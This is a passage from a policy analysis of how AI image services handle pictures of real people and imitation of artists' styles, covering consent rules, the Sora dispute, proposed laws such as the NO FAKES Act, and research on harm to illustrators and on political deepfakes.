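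Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers must build in adequate technical safeguards before they offer a system in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law. X already had to assess the risks of its services, and its three annual reports never mentioned Grok, so she would rather see regulators enforce that duty vigorously. But that duty also requires the company to act before anyone is hurt, so her objection does not support leaving tools unregulated.

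### Does the Grok case justify banning depiction?

Defenders of the middle position can reply that Grok failed because it lacked limits on uses. People were angry that it edited pictures to undress women and children, and hardly anyone complained that it could draw politicians. A service that followed OpenAI's March 2025 rules should have refused those edits and still drawn Kim with his ukulele. The new European ban takes the same approach, covering intimate and sexually explicit pictures but not other depictions.

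A ban on public figures would also have missed many of the victims. If it had worked, it would have protected celebrities and politicians, but most people whose photographs appear on X are not famous, and no blocklist contains their names. Users also didn't need to name anyone, because they supplied the photograph. A rule against sexualising any real person covers private people as well as famous ones.

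Such rules still need filters that work. OpenAI tested 4o image generation on 364 erotic-content prompts written or selected by people, and the full set of safeguards avoided a rule-breaking result about 98% of the time. That is a decent result, though it covers all erotic content, not only pictures of real people, and 2% of a very large number of attempts would still be a lot of pictures. Someone who distrusts the filters might want a ban on depicting public figures as a second barrier, but the ban would need filters too, to recognise faces.

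The exact limits are also disputable. Musk's picture of Starmer in a bikini is crude political mockery, but the same edit of a private woman's holiday photograph is sexual harassment. X's January restriction on revealing clothing would cover both, while the European ban probably covers neither, because it applies only to images showing intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. To allow the picture of Starmer and refuse the one of the private woman, a company would have to consider who the subject is, and so make the judgement about importance that Jang hoped to avoid.

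The reply is weakest on political deception. A filter can detect that a picture is sexual, but not that someone will caption an ordinary-looking photograph of Kim as news. The Grok case therefore provides little evidence about whether limits on uses can stop deception. One partial answer is to be more permissive with pictures that nobody would mistake for photographs. In *Feature Request*, on OpenAI's developer forum, tong-118 asked the company to judge painted portraits of public figures separately from photorealistic images, because the portraits are much less likely to deceive. A respondent passed the idea to the team as a possible improvement.

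## The case for making consent the test

People who favor a consent test think an image service should decide mainly by whether the person it depicts or imitates has agreed, and that the name in the prompt and the content of the picture matter much less. Under this test, Musk's picture of Starmer in a bikini and the same edit of a private woman's photograph are both easy cases, since neither person agreed. It is hard to distinguish the two under a rule about uses.

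Making consent the test has some advantages over the other two views. The company leaves the decision to the person affected, so it doesn't have to judge who is important or which jokes are worth making. Scheffler could generate pictures in his own style, or let his publisher do so, which a strict living-artist rule prevents. The same test covers both artists and public figures. The EU already applies it to sexual pictures, through a new ban on intimate images made without the person's explicit agreement.

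### Opting out, opting in and selling a licence

Since March 2025, OpenAI has offered public figures an *opt-out* in ChatGPT, which means the service can depict them until they object. For living people in Sora, a video app it released at the end of September 2025, OpenAI chose an *opt-in*, which means the service can depict them only after they agree.

The default matters a great deal because most people never fill in a form to change it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 illustrators ever contact the company. An opt-out rule would let the service imitate at least 950 of them, and an opt-in rule at most 50, even if the illustrators' opinions were the same in both cases.

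A *licence* adds payment and terms. In October 2024, for example, SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and broadcasters, signed an agreement with Ethovox, a company that voice actors own and manage. Performers could choose to license their voices for a general voice model Ethovox was building, with pay and protections that the union had negotiated. SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that some voice actors would want nothing to do with AI companies.

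The Ethovox licence covers training, so it addresses the complaint that Ortiz and other artists care about most. A licence to imitate is separate. Scheffler might let a company train on his pictures for a fee but refuse to let its customers request pictures of foxes in his style, or he might charge more for that.

### The Sora dispute

Sora's rules for living people were fairly strict on paper. New users recorded themselves from several angles and spoke to the camera, and the app could then put them into generated videos. OpenAI first called this feature "cameo" and later "characters". According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users decided who else could use their likeness, could withdraw permission at any time, and could see every video that included them, including drafts made by other people. They could also set conditions, such as that their likeness always wear a fedora.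 OpenAI said it would take measures to block depictions of public figures who had not joined the feature.

Other rights holders got weaker protection. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* describes an opt-out for copyrighted works that required a studio to report specific violations and did not let it exclude everything it owned with one request.

The dead had even less protection. Users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X, none of whom could have recorded a cameo. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* reports that realistic videos of Martin Luther King spread widely, including some that showed him stealing from a grocery store and saying racist things. King's daughter Bernice wrote "Please stop," and Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her videos of her late father, the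 actor Robin Williams.

OpenAI changed course in stages over the following three weeks. Within days of the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the app would no longer allow such portrayals by default and that rights holders would be able to opt in. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that two large talent agencies, Creative Artists Agency (CAA) and United Talent Agency, opted their clients out anyway. An opt-in system should already have excluded those clients, so the agencies evidently didn't trust it.

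On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop making videos of King. OpenAI still saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but now accepted that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over their likenesses. Other estates could also ask OpenAI to block videos of the people they represented. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that OpenAI had not explained who counted as a historical figure or whether each family had to make its own request.

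Four days later, SAG-AFTRA (2025) published a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, OpenAI and the agencies about Sora videos that had used Cranston's face and voice without his agreement or any payment. OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards, and promised to respond quickly to complaints. The union's president, Sean Astin, called opt-in "the only way to do business".

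OpenAI's rules allowed the videos of King, so the company had to change the rules. But the rules already forbade the videos of Cranston, and the safeguards failed to stop them. Even the right consent rule may do little to protect someone whose face the service fails to recognise.

OpenAI kept adjusting the scheme. *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026) describes a stricter setting that users could turn on to limit embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. OpenAI had also begun letting people make videos from photographs of family and friends if the uploader declared that everyone pictured had consented. Sora closed on 26 April 2026, so its opt-in scheme lasted just under seven months.

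For much of that time OpenAI had two consent rules. A Sora video of Cranston required his permission, but ChatGPT was allowed to make a still picture of him unless he had objected. OpenAI said that Sora's realism, motion and sound called for tighter policies than pictures did. That is a reason to be stricter about video, but a photorealistic still can also deceive people, and Cranston hadn't agreed to either one.

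### Laws that would require consent

The NO FAKES Act, which OpenAI supports, would create a national right in the United States for people to authorise digital replicas of their own voice or appearance. It is not yet law. Galindo (2026) reported on 21 November, in *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, that the head of CAA was still calling on Congress to pass it.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in May, defines a replica narrowly, as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is "readily identifiable as ...". This definition would cover a photorealistic image of Kim Jong-un but not a cartoon of him.

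The bill also sets out the terms of valid consent. A living adult could license a replica for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. For a child, the limit would be five years, and a court would have to approve. Different rules could apply under a union agreement that covers replicas. People could not permanently sign away the right while alive, which would protect a young actor from losing it for good in a first contract.

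Under the bill, liability would fall mainly on people who publish unauthorised replicas and on platforms that keep hosting them after a complaint. A company that offers an image generator would be liable only if the product was designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, was marketed for that purpose, or had little other commercial use. ChatGPT meets none of these conditions. The bill would therefore make consent a condition of publishing a realistic picture of someone, and an image service that checked consent before generating one would go further than the bill requires.

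Tennessee already has a law of this kind, the ELVIS Act of 2024. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) says it creates a right to one's voice and visual likeness and protects record labels that have contracts with artists. The Senate bill borrows from the Tennessee law. According to the Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, the bill would override future state laws on replicas, so Tennessee's existing law would presumably survive.

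Denmark is considering a similar law. Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without their consent. Stampe hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Artists would get extra protection against imitations of their performances, which would help singers but not illustrators.

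The Danish government wants platforms to remove such imitations quickly. According to a European Parliamentary Research Service analysis (2026) of an earlier draft, the law would make them illegal content, so the EU's existing removal procedures would apply. But the Danish Ministry of Culture has acknowledged that the rules would apply only in Denmark, so a picture that a platform removed there could stay visible in other countries. Unlike Denmark, Cyprus has already passed a law, creating a right in March 2026 against deepfakes of a person's physical characteristics or performances, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

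Protections for artists' styles are only proposals. Adobe's Federal Anti-Impersonation Right (FAIR) Act of 2023 targeted people who use AI to intentionally imitate an artist's style for profit. Under the CREATOR Act, its current successor in the US House of Representatives, an artist's consent would matter when someone sold or publicly distributed the imitation. A parent who printed one picture of a fox for a bedroom wall would probably not need consent.

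### What a service would have to check

A company that wants to go beyond these laws and make consent its own test must first establish who is giving the consent. Sora's recording was a decent check for faces, because an impostor would have had to look and sound like the victim on camera. When a talent agent gives consent, the company must check that the agent represents the client.

Mistakes about identity also do more harm when someone is opted in than when someone is opted out. If a prankster opts Kim Jong-un out, users lose their pictures of Kim until someone notices, but if a stalker opts a woman in, the service will make fake pictures of her with apparent permission. An opt-in therefore needs much better proof of identity than an opt-out. The declaration that Sora later accepted for uploaded photographs was very weak proof, because a harasser would just tick the box. OpenAI seems to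 have known this, as it applied stricter limits to those videos than to videos made with the characters feature.

For styles, a recording or passport proves only that someone is called Axel Scheffler. The service would also need evidence that he is the illustrator, which a publisher could supply, and a way to decide which pictures are in his style. Two illustrators who trained together might each claim the same way of drawing rounded foxes.

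Then the company needs a record of the answers. If every company keeps its own, an artist has to find and contact each one, including new ones. A public register like the one Sag proposed for artists' names would solve much of this. The NO FAKES Act would create a directory at the US Copyright Office, but only for dead people's rights. A useful register would also have to record any conditions on consent. If Scheffler allowed non-commercial pictures for children until 2030, a service would need to read those terms and apply them to a request for a fox in his style.

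Finally, the service has to recognise the person or the style in a request or a finished picture, which Sora failed to do with Cranston. The NO FAKES Act relies on an easier kind of recognition. After a complaint, the Act would require some platforms to remove other copies that match the reported file's *digital fingerprint*, a code calculated from the file. This works well against reposts, but it would not catch a newly generated picture of the same person, which has a different fingerprint and takes only seconds to make.

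### Consent from the dead

Dead people can't consent, so a consent rule must either let someone else decide for them or not cover them. Letting the estate decide seems sensible in King's case. Bernice King objected to videos that demeaned her father, and she pointed out that he had never been an elected official. It is less obvious that Kennedy's relatives should decide how a teacher may depict a president.

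Lawmakers have mostly chosen to let heirs decide for a limited time. In California, heirs control a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, and the earlier Danish draft provided for 50. Under the May text of the NO FAKES Act, the right lasts ten years after death, and heirs can renew it for five years at a time, up to a maximum of 70, if they keep using the likeness publicly and register each renewal. These conditions free likenesses that nobody is using, but they favour families who commercialise a dead relative over those who, like Zelda Williams, want the person left in peace.

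The bill might not have helped with the Sora videos anyway. Roll Call reports that in June the committee added a procedure for registering the rights of people who died in the ten years before the law takes effect. This suggests that people who died earlier, including King in 1968 and Robin Williams in 2014, would have no federal protection.

An image service doesn't have to copy any of these periods. It could, for example, block realistic pictures of people who died recently unless the family agrees, and allow pictures of people who died long ago without consent. A rule that covers only living artists' styles already ends when the artist dies.

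### Who should have to act

The most common objection to an opt-out is that it puts the burden on the people it is supposed to protect. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article about Sora, argues that OpenAI's approach leaves individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse and request its removal, when the company could have prevented it. Kristelia García, a Georgetown law professor quoted by NPR, thinks the approach makes commercial sense because a company may face "little legal downside" until somebody complains. eWeek adds that OpenAI has opposed opt-out proposals, citing implementation problems.

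The opt-out suits famous people fairly well, as its defenders can point out, because a film star has an agent who can send one email. Most private people don't appear in the model's training data often enough for their names to produce their faces. But this leaves out people in between, such as a town councillor or a moderately successful illustrator. The model may be able to imitate them, and they have no one to send the email for them and may not even know that the option exists.

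An opt-in protects artists who do nothing, but it would leave hardly any styles available because most artists will never register. It is close to the living-artist rule with exceptions for artists who consent. The service would still need a list of artists, or some other way to tell that "Axel Scheffler" is an illustrator and not a private individual. Supporters can fairly argue that the exceptions are worth having because they let willing artists earn money and experiment. Unions and guilds could also register many artists at once, much as SAG-AFTRA negotiates for performers.

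### Whether a veto would silence satire

A consent test would let politicians block pictures that mock them. The opt-out in OpenAI's March 2025 system card has no exception for satire. If Kim Jong-un's representatives used it, OpenAI would presumably block the ukulele picture along with any fake news photographs of him.

Laws on replicas generally try to avoid this. The NO FAKES Act exempts "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", as well as news and many historical works, unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. According to the IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service, the earlier Danish draft also exempted satire and criticism of the powerful, except for "misinformation that could seriously endanger the rights or essential interests of others". Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes a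 similar exception in the October bill.

Someone still has to decide when the exception applies. Stampe told reporters that a video made from one of her photographs had shown her saying things she never said. She said it may have carried a satire label, but it still felt like a violation. She expects the line to be difficult to draw and would leave it to the courts. Bernice King similarly said that many of the videos of her father "never rose to the level of free speech". People are not reliable judges of satire about themselves or their families, which is a good reason not to give them the final say.

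Under the NO FAKES Act, a platform that makes no good-faith effort to remove replicas could owe up to $750,000 per work. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Roll Call that this would encourage platforms to remove lawful material. Trendacosta (2026) called the bill "another layer of internet censorship" in *Tell Congress*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Several senators from both parties shared some of these concerns even as the committee approved the bill.

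The sponsors respond with a procedure for contesting removals. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains, the person who posted the material can object, and the platform restores it if the complainant does not sue within 14 days. Knowingly false objections carry a penalty of at least $25,000. The 14-day wait is reasonable for a film clip, but a satirical video taken down at a candidate's request ten days before an election might not return until after the vote.

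An image service can avoid most of this problem by requiring consent only for realistic pictures. The cartoonist could still make a cartoon of Kim with his ukulele, but a picture that could pass for a photograph would need consent from Kim's representatives. This rule would block some good photorealistic satire unless the service made an exception for it, and the service would then have to decide what counts as satire.

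Consent also doesn't protect people who are deceived by a picture its subject agreed to. The influencer and boxer Jake Paul let Sora users depict him, and they made videos of the police confronting him over a hit-and-run that never happened. He reportedly shared another fake, of himself having a meltdown in a Starbucks, on his Instagram account. A politician could similarly consent to a fake photograph of himself rescuing a child from a flood.

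## How much harm imitation and depiction do

People who want image services to refuse artists' names usually think imitation takes a lot of work away from artists, while those who want to allow pictures of public figures by default usually think few of those pictures do much damage. Researchers have tested parts of both claims. There is now fairly good evidence that AI pictures take work from illustrators, but hardly any of it shows that imitation of named artists is the cause. Experiments show that fakes can damage a politician's reputation, but there is little sign so far that they have decided an election.

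### Imitation and automation

Suppose a small publisher would have hired Axel Scheffler to illustrate a book cover, but instead types his name into an image generator to get a cover in his style. Scheffler suffers *harm from imitation*, because he loses the job to a copy of his style. Now suppose a café owner would have paid a local illustrator £200 to draw a fox for the menu, but instead types "friendly fox, ink and watercolour" into the generator and prints the result. The illustrator suffers *harm from automation*, losing £200 even though nobody imitated anyone's style.

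A living-artist rule might save Scheffler's commission, but it wouldn't help the local illustrator, because the café owner never typed an artist's name. So for any study of artists' losses, it matters whether those losses would have happened even if every service had refused every prompt that named an artist.

The rule would also fail to prevent some harm from imitation. *When Style Becomes Substance* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that buyers may recognise an artist's style in a picture even if the prompt never named the artist, and that demand for the originals could fall as a result. The argument includes no figures on how often this happens.

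### How often people type artists' names

People often used artists' names in prompts, at least in the early years. *Stylebreeder* (Zheng, Simsar and colleagues, 2024) collected 1.8 million prompts that about 95,000 people wrote on the art site Artbreeder between July 2022 and May 2024. Of these, 208,000, or nearly 12%, named the Russian illustrator Ilya Kuvshinov, and 81,000 named the Japanese video game artist Akihiko Yoshida.

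These counts can't show that either artist lost a commission. A few users made far more pictures than the rest, so the 208,000 prompts may come from a fairly small group. The average prompt was about 60 words long, so an artist's name was usually only a small part of it. One prompt describes a girl in a spring meadow and then lists four artists. The resulting picture probably doesn't look enough like any one artist's work to replace a commission. This fits Sag's impression that people typed Greg Rutkowski's name mainly to get a polished picture. About three quarters of the Artbreeder images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old open-weight model. Newer models can produce attractive pictures from simpler prompts, so people may type names less often now.

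How much a name matters also depends on how good the imitation is. Shan and colleagues showed artists original work by 23 people alongside AI imitations of it, and 77% of the artists rated the imitations successful or very successful. The cartoonist Joe Dworetzky uploaded samples of his drawings to a generator called Leonardo and felt that its technical skill was "at the level of mine", according to The Daily Cartoonist's *AI as Cartoonist's Assistant*. But Leonardo was working from his drawings, which help a generator more than his name would.

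An automated test gave a lower figure. For *Rethinking Artistic Copyright in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote software that looks for an artist's distinctive style across a set of pictures. They judged about 20% of 372 prolific artists to be at risk of having their style copied. The full paper, *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), also tested whether human artists overlap just as much. For each artist, the team ran the work of the most similar human artist through the same software. It flagged the human's work in only three cases, and even in those it matched the AI pictures with higher confidence.

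When a generator copies an artist's style, it tends to get closer than any other human artist has. This weakens the argument that AI imitation is just ordinary artistic influence. But the same study suggests that the models of early 2024 did not copy most prolific artists closely enough for the test to detect it. Current models probably copy styles more closely.

### What artists report

Surveys are the most common evidence on artists' losses, and they mostly record what artists believe. Of the artists Shan and colleagues surveyed, 24% thought AI art had already affected their job security, and another 53% expected it to within three years. The survey reached people through artists' own networks, and artists worried about AI were presumably more likely to answer.

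Those three years have now passed. In November 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, published a survey describing "lost commissions, tighter budgets, changing briefs", as quoted in Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026). Of the 549 illustrators who answered, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose AI, and more than half reported a fall in income (Corrêa de Brito, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, 2026). The 46% is a better measure than job security because it concerns actual jobs. But it relies on illustrators knowing why a client went elsewhere, and it doesn't separate clients who used AI to imitate the illustrator from clients who just wanted a cheap picture.

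Income figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Only 21% of the 380 illustrators surveyed for *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (Cowan, 2026) felt fairly paid, but illustrators complained about pay long before AI. In a January 2026 survey of British photographers, described in PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI*, the average reported loss to AI rose from £14,400 to £34,900 in a year, yet respondents' overall income rose by 10%. PhotoWorkout attributes the increase in income to photographers still in business taking on more commercial work. That may be right, and it also shows a general problem with these surveys, which miss anyone who has already left the trade.

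Interviews can show how the losses happen. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, Sajjad Hossain recalled an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars. Designers now charge one to three dollars. Hossain blamed first inexperienced freelancers who undercut everyone else, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. Another freelancer, Israt, described a client who justified a low offer by saying "I can do this with AI, too." The threat of using AI was enough to lower the price. Nobody had to copy Israt's style, so a rule about living artists' styles would have made no difference.

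AI also changes the work that artists still get. Most of the artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) strongly disliked generative AI and did not use it, but clients still sent them AI-generated pictures as a starting point.

### What platform data show

The best study of illustrators' output, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026), uses data from Pixiv, a large site for anime and manga art. It examines the effect of the October 2022 launch of NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at this kind of art. It compares illustrators with comic artists, because the generator was much better at single pictures than at keeping a character consistent from panel to panel. Soon after the launch, about 22% of new illustrations on the site were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics. Uploads by the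 two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, so a larger fall among illustrators afterwards was probably due to the generator.

Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The fall was 14.3% for illustrators who mostly linked their posts to commercial sites, and about 15% for the most productive 1%. The least productive half posted about 7% more, perhaps because AI helped them with sketches. Each illustration received roughly 30% fewer new bookmarks, which matters because artists on Pixiv turn attention into paid subscriptions and commissions.

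This design is much stronger than a survey, but it measures posts and attention rather than income, and its data end in March 2023. If the generator also hurt comic artists somewhat, the true effect on illustrators is larger than the estimate.

Kim and colleagues found that bookmarks fell more for franchises that attracted many AI pictures relative to their earlier output. Uploads seemed to follow the same pattern, though the evidence was weaker. So an artist who draws Pokémon characters suffers more when other people generate Pokémon characters. This is closer competition than the café's fox, but it isn't imitation of a particular artist, and a living-artist rule would not block a request for Pikachu. Volume may explain much of the damage, since illustrators who joined after the launch and mainly used AI uploaded about 15 posts a month, compared with fewer than two for established illustrators.

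Data from freelance platforms come closer to measuring commissions. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises several studies of these data. Hui and colleagues found that employment and earnings fell significantly for freelancers in artistic professions, even highly rated ones, after image generators arrived. Demirci and colleagues found a 17% drop in job posts for image creation.

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) found little evidence that earnings had fallen by 2023 in the US artistic occupations most exposed to AI, and mixed results for employment. However, its measure of exposure covers tasks that language models can do, so illustrators could be highly exposed to image generators and still score low on it.

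Apart from the franchise comparison, these studies all measure the general effect of AI. An estimate of harm from imitation would need to compare artists whose names people often typed in prompts with similar artists whose names they didn't, and none of the studies does this. Samuel Goldberg, who studied a marketplace with 62,000 artists and other producers, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that buyers might be writers who need a picture for a blog post or businesses that need one for a pamphlet. Few of these buyers would care whose style the picture was in, which suggests that automation causes more of the harm than imitation does.

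Imitation therefore probably does little harm to most illustrators, whose names have little effect on a model's output, but it could do a lot of harm to a few, such as Scheffler. It may also do harm that income figures don't measure, such as damage to a cartoonist's reputation when an image from ChatGPT carries their forged signature.

### Whether fake pictures change beliefs and votes

To study fakes of public figures, researchers usually assign people at random to see either a fake or something else, then ask what they believe and how they feel about the politician. Random assignment makes it clear that the fake caused any difference between the groups. But participants have to look at the fake, and they see it without the competing news and arguments of a real campaign.

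Fakes do fool people in these conditions, though often no more than a written lie does. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found fake videos about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, more than 40% of a representative American sample believed in scandals that never happened, and the fake videos damaged the politician about as much as other fake news or a negative campaign advertisement did.

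Other experiments suggest that seeing or hearing a fake does make a difference. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish study in which 6% of participants falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, compared with 14% for audio or video deepfakes and 25% for a better deepfake from a paid service. The better deepfake reduced participants' desire to vote for Simon Harris by 23%, but fakes of another politician, Mary Lou McDonald, did not affect voting intentions. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested fake scandals on 2,085 people and found that videos harmed an innocent politician's reputation, while text alone did not. Videos made with older editing tools did as much harm as AI ones.

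A fake can also do damage without fooling anyone. Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands either a real speech or a fake one. In the fakes, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, or a moderate Dutch politician seemed to attack immigrants. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had already supported them. Most of the damage faded within a week.

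The two experiments found different effects from fact-checks. In Dan's experiment, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes removed it. In Hameleers and colleagues' experiment, fact-checks made people more sceptical of the video but did not improve the politician's reputation. Perhaps fact-checks can undo a scandal more easily than a general bad impression, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

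Most of this research used video, while ChatGPT makes still pictures, which may be less persuasive. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared text, AI-generated stills and real videos with misleading context, using false claims about a missing airliner and the war in Ukraine. The visual versions were not consistently more effective than text, and only the real video about Ukraine had a clear advantage. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, tested AI labels, fact-check labels and notes from other users on false pictures about climate change and immigration, and found that labelling had limited impact overall.

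### Fakes in real elections

Incident databases count the fakes people have noticed. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, introduced in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, collects politically relevant fake videos and images and codes each by hand. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* covers 231 fakes from the 2024 US campaign and finds that they tended to spike before major election events. In Brazil, Agência Lupa and FAAP counted at least 40 AI-made political fakes that went viral from February to June 2026, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026).

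Such counts miss unreported incidents, and they can't show whether a fake changed any votes. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, used the incidents database to argue that deepfakes will probably have a significant effect on future elections. That forecast may be right, but the count alone doesn't support it.

Running a detector over ordinary posts is a better way to measure how common fakes are. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) did this and found that most of the fakes reached small audiences, usually from accounts with few followers. Highly realistic fabrications were rare but got more engagement than most other political fakes. The detector missed some fakes, so the true number was higher. These findings suggest that image services should concentrate on pictures that could pass for evidence and worry less about obvious jokes.

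Government-controlled media and political campaigns also publish fakes. In Hungary's 2026 campaign, AI-generated political images dominated the Facebook pages of government-controlled media, according to Political Capital (2026). In the United States, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) found that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. Campaigns ultimately spent $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

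Republicans then lost heavily. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. These results are weak evidence about any one advertisement's effect, because Republicans might have done even worse without the AI advertisements, and many such advertisements don't deceive anyone. But if AI fakes were decisive, spending $187 million should have produced some sign of it.

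The existence of fakes also lets politicians dismiss real footage as fake. Researchers call the benefit they get from this the *liar's dividend*. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that politicians who falsely called a real video a deepfake came across as better leaders than they otherwise would have. A public-figure rule can't do much about this. The excuse works because people know that convincing fakes exist, and they will still know that if ChatGPT refuses to draw public figures.

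### Sexual pictures and harm to dignity

Sexual fakes of well-known women are common enough to affect politics in many countries. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, spoke publicly in May 2026 about a viral fake of herself. *Fact check* (Wesolowski and Ali, 2026) lists Kamala Harris, Claudia Sheinbaum and Ursula von der Leyen among the other targets. Before the 2024 British general election, a sexually explicit website carried altered pictures of more than 30 female candidates, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Entertainers are targets too, and Zheng and colleagues found celebrities' names in sexual prompts on Artbreeder. These reports show that powerful and famous people are targeted, but not how often.

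*AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* describes an experiment in which 1,904 Americans saw explicit, private or neutral pictures of an invented politician in a mock social media feed. The explicit pictures made participants trust the politician less, see the politician as less competent and be less willing to vote for them. The effects were larger for male politicians, which the researchers had not expected. The effect on a real, well-known politician may be smaller because voters already have other information about them.

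The experiment found no sign that seeing the pictures reduced participants' political ambition. This is weak evidence against the common claim that sexual fakes drive women out of politics, because seeing one fake of a stranger is very different from expecting to become the next target. The Parliament's *How sexually explicit deepfakes undermine democracy and women's role in the EU* adds that attacks on male politicians more often concern their competence or policies, while attacks on women exploit their bodies.

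Votes also don't measure the main harm, which is to the dignity of the people depicted. Penny Mordaunt, a former British minister, called the sexual fakes of her "deliberately humiliating and violent", as quoted in the AI Incident Database. Her complaint doesn't depend on anyone thinking the pictures were real. An "AI-generated" caption would remove most of the harm from a fake news photograph of Kim Jong-un, which comes mainly from people believing it, but the same caption on a sexual fake would leave the humiliation intact. A survey of voters can't measure that humiliation, so the testimony of the people depicted is better evidence than another experiment.

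Harm to dignity should justify refusals only within limits, since a good political cartoon can also humiliate its subject. Zheng and colleagues gave "angry Joe Biden screaming, red-faced, steam coming from ears" as an example of a potentially harmful prompt, but it sounds like an ordinary newspaper cartoon. Politicians have to tolerate ridicule of their conduct in office, but not strangers making pornography of them.

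The evidence of serious harm is stronger for sexual pictures than for deceptive stills. But in the worst case, a convincing fake released just before a close election could affect millions of people before anyone corrected it.

### What would change people's minds

The competition argument for the living-artist rule depends on whether artists who were often named in prompts lost more work than similar artists who were rarely named. OpenAI's refusal of living artists' names from October 2023 offers a possible test, although users could switch to other generators. If both groups' commissions fell by the same amount, the competition argument would be much weaker. If the often-named artists lost more commissions, and recovered somewhat when services blocked their names, people who want to allow styles by default should accept the rule.

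The Canadian and American evidence on pictures of public figures should already make supporters of a total ban somewhat less confident. Opponents of a total ban should change their minds if ordinary-looking stills from a mainstream service are found to shift votes in a real campaign, with the effect lasting until polling day.

Evidence about income and votes matters less to people who think the test should be consent. Mordaunt would have been wronged even if she had gained votes, and Scheffler may object to imitation that doesn't reduce his income. The evidence matters more to people who hope licences will protect artists' livelihoods. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a platform that sells both creators' work and AI-generated content. The platform needs creators to keep participating, and the idea seems to be that payments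 can keep them there while AI takes more of their sales. If real licences worked that way, artists who want control over their work would still have a reason to demand consent, but those who mainly want to keep their commissions would need some other protection.

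## Rewriting the prompt so that the name disappears

A company that wants to limit imitation of living artists or pictures of politicians can remove the name from a request and draw the rest, instead of refusing it. A user who asks for a fox in Scheffler's style still gets a fox, and a user who asks for Kim Jong-un with a ukulele gets somebody with a ukulele. This is a good compromise only if removing the name also removes the artist's style or the politician's face, and keeps most of what the user wanted.

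### How DALL·E 3 removed a name

In 2023 ChatGPT's chat model worked from a long set of written instructions, which The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reprinted in full. OpenAI had not confirmed the text, but the model gave the same answer to users with different accounts, so it was probably genuine. A request for a real person went through roughly these steps:

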